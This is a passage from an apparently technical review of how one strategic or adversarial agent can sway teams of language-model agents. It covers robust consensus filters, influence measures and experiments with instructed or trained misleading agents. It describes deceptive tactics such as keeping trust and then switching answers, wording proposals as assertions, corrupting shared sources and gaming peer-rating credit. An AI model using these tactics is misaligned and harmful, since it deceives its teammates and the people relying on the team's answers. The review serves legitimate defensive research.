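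A cleverer attacker could probably defeat the combined version too, because the owner scores only the answer an agent gives before the discussion. An attacker could answer correctly then, keep its full trust, and later claim to have changed its mind. The experiments did not include such an attacker. The defence also needs known answers for a fifth of the real questions. The results table reports only attack success, so it does not show whether the defence reduces accuracy when every member is honest.

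### Ignoring the most extreme neighbours

An honest agent can also limit attackers without knowing who they are. Suppose that at most $F$ of any honest agent's neighbours are attackers. In each round, an honest agent ignores the $F$ highest opinions above its own and the $F$ lowest below its own, or all the opinions on a side that has fewer than $F$. It then averages the remaining opinions with its own. As with the trimmed mean, the remaining opinions lie within the range of honest opinions, so attackers cannot move an honest agent outside that range. If all the honest agents start at 0, they stay at 0, whatever the team's size.

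The filter can also make honest agents ignore each other, depending on a property of the communication graph called robustness. A graph is $r$-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no member in common, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group.

Agents that ignore $F$ neighbours need a graph that is at least $(F+1)$-robust to guarantee consensus. If it isn't, there are two separate groups in which every agent has at most $F$ neighbours outside its group. If one group starts at 0, the other at 1 and everyone else in between, every agent in the first group ignores all the higher opinions it sees, and every agent in the second ignores all the lower ones. Neither group ever changes its opinion, even without an attacker.

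Seven agents can get stuck like this in a graph that is not 2-robust, even if each has at least three neighbours. Suppose agents 1 to 3 all read each other, agents 4 to 7 do the same, and three links, 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6, join the groups. Agents 1 to 3 blame change A for the crash and agents 4 to 7 blame change B. With $F = 1$, each agent sees at most one dissenter and ignores it, so the team stays split three to four.

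With a real attacker, $(F+1)$-robustness may not be enough. When $F=1$, an agent may have two dissenting neighbours, one of which is the attacker. If the attacker pretends to agree with the agent, only one honest dissenter is left, and the filter removes it. A $(2F+1)$-robust graph always suffices. Among $2F+1$ neighbours outside the group, at most $F$ are attackers and the filter removes at most $F$ more, so at least one honest opinion gets through.

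For one attacker in a team of seven, that means a 3-robust graph. The complete graph, with 21 links, is 4-robust, but 16 links are enough for 3-robustness. In one such graph, agents 1 to 5 all read each other, and agents 6 and 7 are each linked to agents 1, 2 and 3. Of any two separate groups among the first five, the smaller has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group. Adding an agent with three links preserves the property, because a group containing only that agent has three neighbours outside it. A star of any size is only 1-robust, because two leaves, each treated as a group, have one outside neighbour each. A leaf that ignores one dissenting neighbour is safe from a hostile hub but can't learn from an honest one.

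Like the trimming of unusual rankings, the filter can discard an honest member's correct minority answer. It is also designed for agents that compute averages, which language models in conversation do not do. A program could enforce the filter by removing messages before the agents read them, but a remaining message could still influence an agent more than it would in an average. With four unordered options, the program would also need a rule for which answers count as extreme.

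### Predicting where a discussion tips

Abedini and colleagues fitted their parameters to discussions that had already begun, but a designer would prefer to know beforehand how a team will behave. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, tried to predict discussions from measurements of a single agent. None of the agents was strategic, but the results bear on how many members someone would have to win over.

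The groups had 32 agents, who judged claims about climate change for eight rounds, and each agent read only some of the others' messages. Fukushima first put 31,824 separate queries to one model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, varying how many messages it read and how many supported the right side. If $l$ of $k$ messages do, the probability that the agent chooses the right side is roughly

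$$\sigma\!\left(h + \frac{\beta_T\, l + \beta_F\,(k-l)}{1+0.9k}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weight $\beta_T$ is positive and $\beta_F$ negative, so each message pulls towards its own side. The number $h$ is the agent's leaning before it reads anything, which depends on the claim. Because of the denominator, each message counts for less as the inbox grows, and ten messages on the same side together pull less than twice as hard as one.

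Fukushima used this rule to calculate the share of agents expected to be right in the next round for any share in the current one. The resulting curve can be S-shaped, in which case the group has a tipping point, a starting share above which it moves to the right answer and below which it moves to the wrong one. The Friedkin–Johnsen model has no tipping points because its final opinions change in proportion to the starting ones.

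The calculation predicted that the groups would always find the right answer if agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. Fukushima registered this prediction before running 1,414 discussions, and the prediction failed. The right side won fewer than half the discussions for every share of agents that started out right, and only 28 to 45 per cent when that share was three quarters.

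The measured message weights were accurate, but the starting leanings were not, because the prediction used an average $h$ from one set of claims and the claims in the experiment had lower values. With each claim's own value, the same weights reproduced the outcomes closely. The eight-round limit also made the registered test stricter than the theory, which describes the outcome a discussion approaches if it continues indefinitely.

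Groups of this model leaned toward affirming the claim as worded. When Fukushima negated four false claims, making them true, the groups still converged on affirming them. A strategic member that drafts the proposal for such a team could therefore gain an advantage by phrasing its answer as an assertion for the others to confirm.

The method did much better on a second model, Qwen3 with eight billion parameters. From measurements of single agents on each claim, it correctly predicted the type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions, which covered eight claims and two reading limits. In the 11 conditions with a tipping point, the prediction was off by 0.04 on average. Fukushima had registered the rule for selecting the eight claims but recalculated the predictions with the final estimation method, so they were not fully preregistered. They are still an out-of-sample test, because the fit used no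 discussion data.

For one claim, the predicted tipping point was a correct share of about 0.70. In a group of 32, 23 correct agents make up a share of 0.72 and 22 make up 0.69, so one member switching sides at the start could change the expected outcome. Far from the tipping point, a single switch would matter little. An attacker that never changed its mind would have more influence than a member that switched once, because it would keep influencing the others in every round. The experiment included no such attacker, and the observed tipping points are not precise enough to detect the effect of one agent in 32.

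### Random failures and corrupted questions

Designers can also choose a graph by testing how well it copes with broken agents. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, made each agent give a random response with probability $p$ in every round, measured the team's accuracy $F(p)$, and defined resilience as

$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp.$$

A team that keeps its full accuracy when members fail scores 1. A team that guesses at random from the start also scores 1, because failures cannot make it worse, so the measure is useful only alongside $F(0)$.

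On a task about valid chess moves, 30 teams with random communication graphs outperformed a single agent by a wide margin as the failure rate rose. Teams with more agents and links were generally more resilient. In another comparison, a hierarchical graph was more resilient than a centralised one with the same number of agents and links, and better prompts also helped. Zhou and colleagues then trained a language model to propose resilient graphs for a given number of agents and links. Testing each graph takes hours, so they used a second model to predict whether a team will answer a question correctly. Its predictions were correct on 86 per cent of held-out cases.

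The advice to add links does not hold when a member is strategic. Random failures push in different directions and change from round to round, so they tend to cancel out, while an attacker pushes the same way every time. The attacker's own links also spread its influence. In the ten-agent example with stubbornness 0.1, an attacker at a leaf moves the other leaves to 0.32, but in the complete graph, with 45 links instead of nine, it moves everyone to 0.50. Evidence on both random failures and strategic members counts against a central hub.

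Adding members protects a group even less when the question itself is corrupted. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) had six open models answer mathematics questions up to 25 times each and took a majority vote, with no discussion. The questions contained stray punctuation or common misspellings. In one problem, about a woman who eats three of her ducks' eggs for breakfast, "She eats three" became "The eats three". A model then treated the ducks as eating the eggs, left out the four eggs the woman bakes with, and answered 26 instead of 18.

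Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy rose from 66 per cent with one voter to 77 per cent with 25, and most of the gain came from the first five voters. But the share of correct answers that the corruption turned into wrong ones hardly fell overall. It declined with more voters on the two easier benchmarks and stayed about the same on the harder ones. Real misspellings did the most harm, and with 25 voters they still typically overturned more than one correct answer in ten.

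Alavi and colleagues suggest that the corruption pushes every voter towards the same mistake, but they did not test this, for example by giving each voter a differently corrupted copy. The explanation fits the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which every honest agent's final opinion is a weighted average of starting opinions. A corrupted question shifts all the starting opinions at once, including those of any extra agents who read the same text. A strategic member that summarises the question for its teammates, or fetches the document they all rely on, could deliberately cause the same shift before any of them votes or speaks.

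## How one member's influence on a team is measured

In voting theory, a member's influence is the probability that its ballot is pivotal, and in the Friedkin–Johnsen model it is a trust weight. Experimenters use several other measures, which can give very different figures for the same member. In the earlier team of seven, members vote on questions with two options and are each right with probability 0.7. The team is right with probability 0.874 if all its members are honest and 0.744 if one always votes for the wrong option.

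### Removing a member

The cheapest measure is leave-one-out. If $v(S)$ is the accuracy of a team made up of the members in $S$, and $N$ is the whole team, member $i$ scores

$$\Delta_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

An honest member of the honest team scores 0.874 − 0.837 = 0.037. The always-wrong member scores 0.744 − 0.837 = −0.093, so the team would do better without it. Scoring all seven members requires testing eight line-ups, the full team and the seven possible teams of six.

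Leave-one-out fails when members duplicate each other. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent's score drops to zero if another agent can do the same work. If two agents both know the answer, each would score zero, even if removing both would make the team fail. Teams built from copies of one model are especially prone to this problem.

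*Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out to test whether strong models also contribute most to a team. The experiments covered five pools of models and twelve ways of combining them, including debate and routing, on twelve datasets. In 12 of 15 comparisons, a model's accuracy alone had no significant relationship with its leave-one-out score. In the other three, the correlation was at most 0.29. A designer therefore can't tell from a leaderboard which member the team depends on. Noise may explain some of the weak correlation, though, because each leave-one-out score is the difference between two uncertain accuracies.

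Leave-one-out can also measure influence on a verdict when nobody knows the right answer. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, had GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 vote on whether an answer contained each required claim. They left out one judge at a time and counted how often the other two disagreed. GPT-5.4 held the deciding vote on 22.0 per cent of claims, Claude on 14.0 and Gemini on 11.1. GPT-5.4 decided most often because the share of claims it passed, 53.6 per cent, fell between Claude's 63.5 and Gemini's 41.7.

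All three judges were honest, but the figures also put an upper limit on how many verdicts a dishonest judge could change. The judges voted separately, so if GPT-5.4 always reversed its honest vote, exactly 22 per cent of the verdicts would change. The figures don't show which judge was right.

### Replacing a member

Leave-one-out measures what a team would gain or lose by removing a member. Replacement measures what it would lose if an attacker took an honest member's place. In the team of seven, replacement loses the team 0.130, the 0.037 that the honest member contributed plus the 0.093 that the attacker takes away. Replacement also keeps the team the same size, whereas removing one of seven voters makes ties possible.

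Studies measure the effect of replacing an honest member with a strategic one in three ways. Suppose the honest team is right on 50 per cent of questions, and the strategic member turns 10 per cent of all questions from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right, perhaps because an unconvincing lie makes the others check their work. The accuracy lost is 10 − 5 = 5 points. The flip rate is 10 + 5 = 15 per cent. The attack success rate, which includes only questions the honest team got right, is 10/50 = 20 per cent. Some studies define attack success differently. Abedini and colleagues count the honest agents that an attacker converts, so their rates are not comparable with rates based on team answers.

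Testing each replacement takes only two line-ups, but the result applies only to one attack from one seat. A cleverer attack might do more damage, so the measured loss is not an upper limit.

Flip rates also need to be compared with how often an honest team's results differ between runs. If every run of the honest team is independently right with probability 0.874, two runs differ in correctness on 2 × 0.874 × 0.126 = 22 per cent of questions with no attacker. The honest team and a fresh run of the compromised team differ on 32 per cent. In a vote without discussion, an experimenter can avoid this variation between runs by storing the other six ballots and changing only the seventh.

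To measure what strategy adds, it is fairer to compare the attacker with an honest member that believes the same wrong answer, for example because the experimenter gave it misleading evidence. An ordinary honest member is usually right, so the 13-point loss measured against it combines the effect of holding a wrong answer with the effect of pushing it dishonestly. In a two-option vote, an honest member with the same wrong answer casts the same ballot as the attacker, so strategy adds nothing.

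In the Borda count on the crashed program, agent 7 has more influence when it ranks strategically than it would if it were honestly mistaken. If it believed that change B was to blame and ranked the changes in the order B, A, C, D, then A and B would tie at 16 points and A would win the tie-break. Its strategic ranking, which puts A last, makes B win. The difference could be larger in a discussion, because the other members can talk an honestly mistaken member out of its error.

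### Voting power

When ballots have different weights, two indices from the theory of voting show how much power the weights give. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the members in $S$ have enough votes to win and 0 if they don't. The Banzhaf index is the share of the possible groups of other members for which member $i$'s vote turns defeat into victory:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

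The Shapley value averages the same differences over every order in which the members could join the group:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Suppose three agents have weights 3, 2 and 2, and a proposal needs a total weight of 4 to pass. Any two agents can pass it together, but none can alone. Each agent is therefore decisive when exactly one of the other two votes in favour, which happens in two of the four possible combinations of their votes. All three have a Banzhaf index of 1/2 and a Shapley value of 1/3, so the extra weight gives the first agent no extra power.

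If the quota rises to 5, the two lighter agents can no longer win together. The first agent is now decisive in three of four cases and each of the others in one. Their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

In a confidence-weighted vote under majority rule, suppose three members each have a weight of 2. A member that exaggerates its confidence until its weight is 3 gains nothing, because the other two together can still outvote it. If its weight reaches 4, they no longer can.

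The indices show how a rule distributes power, and a program can calculate them quickly without running the agents. But they overstate how often a member can use that power. The Banzhaf index, for example, treats every combination of votes as equally likely. For seven equal voters it is 20/64, or 0.31, but when each agent has an accuracy of 0.7, the other six split evenly only 18.5 per cent of the time. For the three judges of Shaik and colleagues, the index would be 0.5 each, compared with measured rates of 0.11 to 0.22.

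### Shapley values for accuracy

The same formulas divide the credit for a team's performance among its members if $v(S)$ is the team's accuracy. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that Shapley values split the credit equally among duplicate answers sampled from one model, while leave-one-out can undervalue them. Under Shapley values, if either of two agents could solve a problem alone, each gets half the credit. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) applies Shapley values to teams of language models and treats a negative value as a sign that an agent lowers the team's performance.

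The table compares the measures for the always-wrong member in the team of seven. An empty team counts as guessing, with accuracy 0.5.

| Measure | Result | Line-ups to run |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.093 | 2 |
| Replacement of an honest member | −0.130 | 2 |
| Banzhaf value for accuracy | −0.206 | 128 |
| Shapley value for accuracy | −0.237 | 128 |

The last two results are larger because they include small teams, down to the attacker working alone, where one bad vote does great damage. Data from those small teams is of little use to a designer who runs only teams of seven.

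Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ members requires testing all $2^n$ line-ups. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which measures the importance of an agent's tools, tests the removal of each tool and a random sample of other combinations, reducing the number of runs for eight tools from 256 to 130. Feng and colleagues substitute leave-one-out for the Shapley value and report that it tracks the exact value closely, though the two can still differ a good deal in size, as the table shows.

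Shapley values can also measure the influence of agents that rarely produce the final answer. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes SALE, a system in which four Qwen3 models of different sizes each propose a plan for a task. All four score every plan from 0 to 5, and the system picks a plan by weighing those scores and a measure of the plan's information content against its expected cost. Cheaper models can then improve their plans by studying past auctions, and the model with the winning plan carries out the task.

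The smallest model won few coding auctions, and its running share of tasks rose only from 1.4 to 5.3 per cent. Yet it accounted for between 9 and 26 per cent of the total Shapley value on coding, depending on task difficulty. Alazraki and colleagues attribute this to its scoring of other models' plans and its contributions to the shared memory.

The jury votes are probably only part of the explanation. Without the memory, the smallest model's share on the hardest coding tasks was zero, although the model still scored plans. On the easiest coding tasks, the smallest model working alone reached about 92 per cent of the largest model's accuracy. Four agents that can nearly replace one another each get about a quarter of the Shapley value, even if the system seldom chooses one of them. In separate tests, Alazraki and colleagues shrank the jury and performance fell, which is more direct evidence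 that the votes matter. Measuring one juror's power would require removing its scores while leaving its plans and memory in place.

### Separating the ballot from the message

In a team that talks before it votes, replacement measures the combined effect of a member's ballot and its messages. To separate them, an experimenter can keep the strategic ballot but silence the member during discussion, then show its misleading message but count an honest ballot. Suppose the message lowers the other six agents' accuracy from 0.7 to 0.6. The team's accuracy is then:

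| | Honest ballot | Strategic ballot |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0.874 | 0.744 |
| Misleading message | 0.738 | 0.544 |

The team loses 13.0 points from the ballot alone, 13.6 from the message alone, and 33.0 from both together. The extra 6.4 points are lost because the message makes the other six members split evenly more often, on 27.6 per cent of questions instead of 18.5, so the ballot decides more results. An experiment that tested only the ballot or only the message would miss this extra loss.

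The comparison needs a silent honest member as its baseline, because silence also removes whatever that member would have contributed. Ju and colleagues in effect test only the message, because their final count excludes the strategic member's decision.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can block its attention to a message instead of deleting the message. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, using pairs in which one agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning. They measured how much blocking attention to one agent's step changed the probabilities of the next step. After joint training, the reasoning agent had much less influence than the planner, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent.

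The method needs an open model and measures the effect on the next message, not on the final answer. A single estimate can also depend on the exact phrasing of a step, so Zhang and colleagues average over steps with similar meaning in their own training method.

### Trust weights and peer ratings

In a discussion, the fitted trust weights of the Friedkin–Johnsen model show how much each starting opinion counts in each final one. In the complete graph of ten agents with stubbornness 0.1, the attacker's starting opinion has a weight of 0.5 in each honest agent's final opinion, and the nine honest ones have a weight of about 0.06 each on average. Estimating the trust weights doesn't require running extra line-ups, but agents must report probabilities in every round. A shared cause can also look like influence in the fit. If two agents notice the same clue at different times, the later one will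 appear to trust the earlier one.

Agents can also rate each other. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, used such ratings in DyLAN, a system that tries out a large team and keeps its most useful members. In each round, every agent scores the others' previous answers from 1 to 5, and the system scales each agent's scores to add up to 1. For reasoning questions, it divides one unit of credit equally among the agents that gave the final answer, then passes it back round by round:

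$$I_{t-1,i}=\sum_j I_{t,j}\,w_{t-1,i,j}.$$

Here $I_{t,j}$ is agent $j$'s credit in round $t$, and $w_{t-1,i,j}$ is the scaled score agent $j$ gave agent $i$'s previous answer. An agent's importance score is its total credit over all rounds. This method adds one sentence to each prompt and doesn't require known answers.

On five subjects from a general-knowledge test, four agents chosen by importance score got 73.6 per cent right. All seven candidates together got 63.5 per cent, and four chosen at random got 64.8 per cent. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, a model from 2023.

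The importance score approximated the Shapley value poorly, however. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the two in teams of three, where zero means a perfect match. When at least one agent's assigned role suited the subject, the distance was 0.229 thousandths, compared with 0.359 thousandths for a guess that all three agents contributed equally. When no role suited the subject, the score did slightly worse than that guess, at 0.347 thousandths compared with 0.327. The equal guess was very close in both cases, so the agents' contributions probably hardly differed.

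Liu and colleagues did not test a strategic member, which could exploit the score in two ways. Credit starts with the agents that gave the winning answer, even if it is wrong, so a member that persuades the team to accept a wrong answer still receives credit. Its own ratings then help decide who else gets credit.

### How many runs a comparison needs

To distinguish accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, each arm of an experiment needs about

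$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. For 50 against 55 per cent, that is about 1,600. With 100 runs per arm, only a difference of about 20 points is reliably detectable near 50 per cent. Jo's comparison of DecentLLMs with voting used 100 questions, and Abedini and colleagues used 100 from each of two benchmarks. That is enough to detect the large effect of putting an attacker at the hub of a network, but it could easily miss a 5-point loss. Even the accuracy of one team is uncertain at this scale. On a set of hard science questions, Feng and colleagues report 87.9 per cent for one of theirs, with a 95 per cent interval from 80.8 to 93.9.

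Asking both teams the same questions reduces the number needed, because only questions on which the teams differ affect the comparison. In the example with a 15 per cent flip rate and a 5-point loss, about 470 questions would be enough.

Repeated runs improve an estimate less than the same number of independent runs would. Shaik and colleagues collected three answers from each system and had judges grade each answer three times, for nine runs per system. Gradings of the same answer are not independent, so the researchers calculated the margin of error from the three answers alone, which gave ±1.1 points for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Treating the nine runs as independent would have given about ±0.3. New answers varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as new gradings of the same answer, so collecting more answers reduced the error more than regrading existing ones. Likewise, running 100 questions 16 times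 gives 1,600 runs but still only 100 questions, and an attack that happens to suit those questions will look stronger than it is.

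## Experiments with one adversarial member in a discussion

In a discussion, an adversarial member may damage the result both through its own vote and by influencing how others vote. Several research groups have measured the combined effect by placing one such member among language-model agents that debate and then vote or reach a consensus.

### Two honest agents against one adversary

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with one adversarial agent in a team of three. The agents answered a multiple-choice question separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own twice before a majority vote. The researchers gave one agent a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it in every round to keep to that answer. All three agents ran on the same model, either GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 or one of three open models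 with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers drew 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical entrance exams and legal reasoning, and ran them five times.

Accuracy was between 10 and almost 40 per cent lower than in teams of three honest agents. Part of that loss would occur even if the adversary persuaded no one. Amayuelas and colleagues calculate that if honest agents are 80 per cent accurate, one vote that is always wrong is enough to lower the accuracy of a team of three by 25.6 percentage points.

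The adversary votes in both the first round, before any agent has read another's answer, and the last, so the change between the two rounds shows the effect of the messages. The table averages the results over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Honest agents right, first round | Honest agents right, last round | Team vote right, first round | Team vote right, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 73% | 67% | 67% |
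| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 31% | 47% | 23% |
| Yi 1.5 (9 billion) | 53% | 40% | 44% | 33% |
| Qwen 1.5 (14 billion) | 49% | 35% | 41% | 27% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 48% | 26% | 37% | 18% |

The honest agents hold two of the three votes throughout, yet with GPT-3.5 the team's accuracy halves during the discussion. A strict majority of honest members protects a team only if those members do not change their votes. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts the same drift towards a member that never changes its opinion. The table includes no control in which every member is honest. If honest debate would have raised accuracy, as its designers intend, the adversary does more damage than the table shows.

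In one published debate, agents were asked why programs written in C are prone to buffer overflows. The right answer was that some of the language's built-in functions don't check the length of text, but the adversary argued for an option about external memory. One honest agent switched to that option in the second round, calling it the more encompassing explanation. The other switched in the third round, when both other agents supported the wrong answer.

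GPT-4o lost almost no accuracy, but the experiment can't show whether it resists persuasion or persuades badly, because it played both the adversary and the other members. It was also an inconsistent adversary, giving the right answer on 33 per cent of MMLU questions in the first round and 16 per cent in the last.

Amayuelas and colleagues also tried to make the adversary more convincing. When it wrote several arguments and another model picked the most persuasive, the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy from the first round to the last grew by about 7 points for both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Giving the adversary background documents about the question made the drop 2 points larger for GPT-4o teams and 2 points smaller for GPT-3.5 teams, differences too small to interpret on 100 questions.

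Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report a similar range of damage in *When collaboration fails*. One persuasive agent lowered a team's accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 per cent. In their experiments, retrieved background documents could strengthen the attack even when they were poor, because they made flawed arguments look more credible.

One defence is to warn the honest agents that another agent may be trying to mislead them. Amayuelas and colleagues found that a warning generally helped on TruthfulQA, though not for every model. Kraidia and colleagues also found simple warnings unreliable.

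### The partner matters as much as the attack

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, studied an attacker who knows only one of a team's models. In their attack, M-Spoiler, the attacker alters the input so that the agent using this model reaches the wrong conclusion and defends it, without being instructed to lie. The attacker tunes the alteration on the known model by simulating a debate with a stubborn opponent, which makes the misled agent better at holding its position.

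The main task was to label requests as harmful or safe. The other six were judging sentiment, grammar, whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing, and solving algebra and school mathematics problems. Most of the models had seven or eight billion parameters. The table gives results for pairs of agents on the main task, with the attack tuned on the model Qwen2. The attacker imposes an answer if both agents call a harmful request safe. The last column counts every result other than the correct one.

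| Partner of the Qwen2 agent | Attacker's answer imposed | Any result but the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Llama 2 | 57.6% | 95.1% |
| Mistral | 20.1% | 50.0% |
| Guanaco | 15.3% | 34.7% |
| Vicuna | 7.6% | 21.5% |

Without an attack, these pairs went wrong at most 2.5 per cent of the time. Since the task has only two labels, the difference between the columns probably consists of pairs that never agreed. If so, the misled agent often blocked the right answer when it couldn't impose its own.

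The misled agent was the same model in every row, so the spread from 8 to 97 per cent comes from differences between its partners. The result also depended on how firmly the misled agent argued. A simpler attack, tuned without the simulated debate, imposed its answer on 73 per cent of the pairs with Llama 3 and 26 per cent of those with Llama 2. Liu and colleagues add that people easily see that the misled agents' arguments are unconvincing, so a person's impression of a debate may be a poor guide to what will sway another model.

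Asking each agent to check its own answer before the debate somewhat reduced the attack's success. A filter for unusual text stopped some versions of the attack but did little against versions that read like ordinary language.

### Adding honest members

In voting theory, one bad vote matters less as the team grows. Discussion weakens that protection, and experiments have produced conflicting results about how much remains.

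Amayuelas and colleagues tested teams of two to six agents on TruthfulQA, always with one adversary. Larger teams ended with higher accuracy, but their accuracy fell by a similar proportion from round to round. Extending debates to as many as nine rounds did not help either, and honest agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not go back to the right one. Kraidia and colleagues likewise conclude that extra agents or rounds do not reliably protect a team.

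Liu and colleagues tested much larger teams, with up to 100 copies of Llama 3, one of them misled. The attack became less successful as the team grew, which is consistent with one agent facing a larger majority. However, when they enlarged the team and kept the share of misled agents fixed, the attack could become more successful.

Suppose a third of a team's members always vote for the wrong one of two options, and each honest member is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The majority vote is then right with probability 0.49 in a team of three, 0.42 in a team of nine and 0.36 in a team of 21. The right answer needs more than half of all the votes, and in a large team the honest two thirds can reliably supply that only if their accuracy is above 0.75. Below that level, a larger team is more likely to choose the wrong answer. Honest members who start above 0.75 can fall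 below it if the discussion misleads some of them.

A team that recruits more agents from the same source is closer to the case where adversarial members make up a fixed share of the team. If one in ten agents from a provider works for somebody else, a larger team will contain more of them.

### One compromised agent and two

Jamshidi (2026) used newer models and more questions in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Six agents, two each on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, discussed 1,317 factual questions for five rounds. In one condition, a single compromised agent introduced false claims in the first round. In another, two compromised agents supported each other's false claims to create the impression of agreement.

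Jamshidi's overall results give an accuracy of 0.986 with no compromised agent, 0.781 with one and 0.903 with two. A later table gives 0.982, 0.786 and 0.817 for the same conditions. The figures for two compromised agents differ by almost nine points, far more than chance would produce on 1,317 questions, and the preprint does not explain why. One of the models also appears as Qwen2.5-7B in one table and Qwen3.8-Max elsewhere. In both sets of results, one compromised agent lowered the team's accuracy by about 20 points, but these inconsistencies are a reason to treat even that figure with caution.

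In both tables, two cooperating attackers did less harm than one working alone. But the lone attacker introduced more false claims (2,720) than the pair did together (2,185), so the experiment doesn't show what a second attacker adds.

In Jamshidi's experiments, accuracy under attack fell as the discussion went on, from 0.864 after one round to 0.762 after ten. It also fell with team size, from 0.836 for three agents to 0.768 for twelve. Amayuelas and colleagues, however, found that larger teams ended up more accurate. Jamshidi says the "adversarial conditions" stayed the same in the larger teams, which could mean the same number of compromised agents or the same share. If it was the share, the two findings are compatible.

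Jamshidi's defence checks each claim with a separate verifier, gives less weight to agents that make many unsupported claims, and excludes the worst ones. With one compromised agent, it raised accuracy from 0.781 to 0.836, recovering roughly a quarter of the loss. The defence depends on the verifier. A corrupted verifier lowered accuracy more than either group of compromised agents did, to 0.750 with the defence off.

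### An insider that only has to prevent agreement

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, tested an adversary trying to prevent agreement in a task with no right answer. They used a gathering game like that of Ju and colleagues, with the same stubborn, suggestible and neutral profiles. Three honest agents running on GPT-4o start at random positions on a line from 0 to 20 and have ten rounds to meet at one position. The profiles allow ten combinations of three agents. A fourth agent, the insider, tries to keep the others apart, and a neutral agent replaces it in the baseline runs.

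Sun and colleagues compared two kinds of insider, one prompted and one trained. The prompted insider is a language model with a hidden instruction to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. To build the trained insider, they recorded 1,000 discussions and fitted a model that predicts how honest agents move. They then used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to find effective moves against that model. The trained insider chooses only a position, which a program inserts into a ready-made message. The table shows the share of runs that ended in agreement, with 50 runs for each combination.

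| Honest agents | No insider | Prompted insider | Trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten combinations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Three suggestible | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Two stubborn, one suggestible | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| One of each kind | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Two stubborn, one neutral | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the trained insider is the stronger attacker. In 500 runs with each insider, the honest agents reached agreement 430 times when the insider was prompted and 417 times when it was trained. The gap is 2.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −2 to 7. If the two insiders were equally effective, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four. The trained insider did more damage in five of the ten combinations and less in the other five. It also lengthened the average discussion from 4.56 rounds to 4.91, only just more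 than chance would explain.

The damage from either insider is much clearer. The prompted insider lowered agreement by 9.2 points, with an interval of about 6 to 13.

Training may still have helped against particular teams. The trained insider did much better against teams of two stubborn agents and one suggestible agent, and against teams with one agent of each kind. These were the two largest gaps in its favour out of ten comparisons, so the experiment would need to be repeated before anyone relied on them. The trained insider also could not write its own arguments, so the comparison provides little evidence about what training could do for an adversary that can.

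With two stubborn agents and a neutral one, agreement was higher with an insider than without. This is probably partly chance, since the baseline of 0.82 is by far the lowest of the ten. The design may also have contributed. If the extra neutral agent in the baseline must also gather, four agents have to meet in those runs but only three in the runs with an insider, and the experiment would understate the insider's damage in every combination.

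### What an instructed adversary can and cannot show

In most of these experiments, researchers instructed or trained the adversarial member to mislead the others. The results therefore show what such a member can do, but not how often an agent would start to act strategically by itself. These adversaries also pushed a fixed answer on every question. A strategic member in real use might target only the questions on which the others seem unsure, and might then do more damage.

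Most of the evidence comes from older or small models. A newer model might be harder to persuade, but it might also argue better, and these changes would have opposite effects on the adversary's influence. Testing them separately requires teams in which the adversary and the honest agents run on different models, with every model playing both parts. Liu and colleagues vary the listener in this way in their pairs, but they use small models and an attack through the input.

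Except in the gathering game, the researchers also chose questions with known answers so that they could count errors. An honest agent can defend a right answer to such a question by pointing to a fact or repeating a calculation. A team choosing between two business plans may have no such check, so a persuasive member could have more influence. None of the experiments measures whether this happens.

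### Letting a minority interrupt

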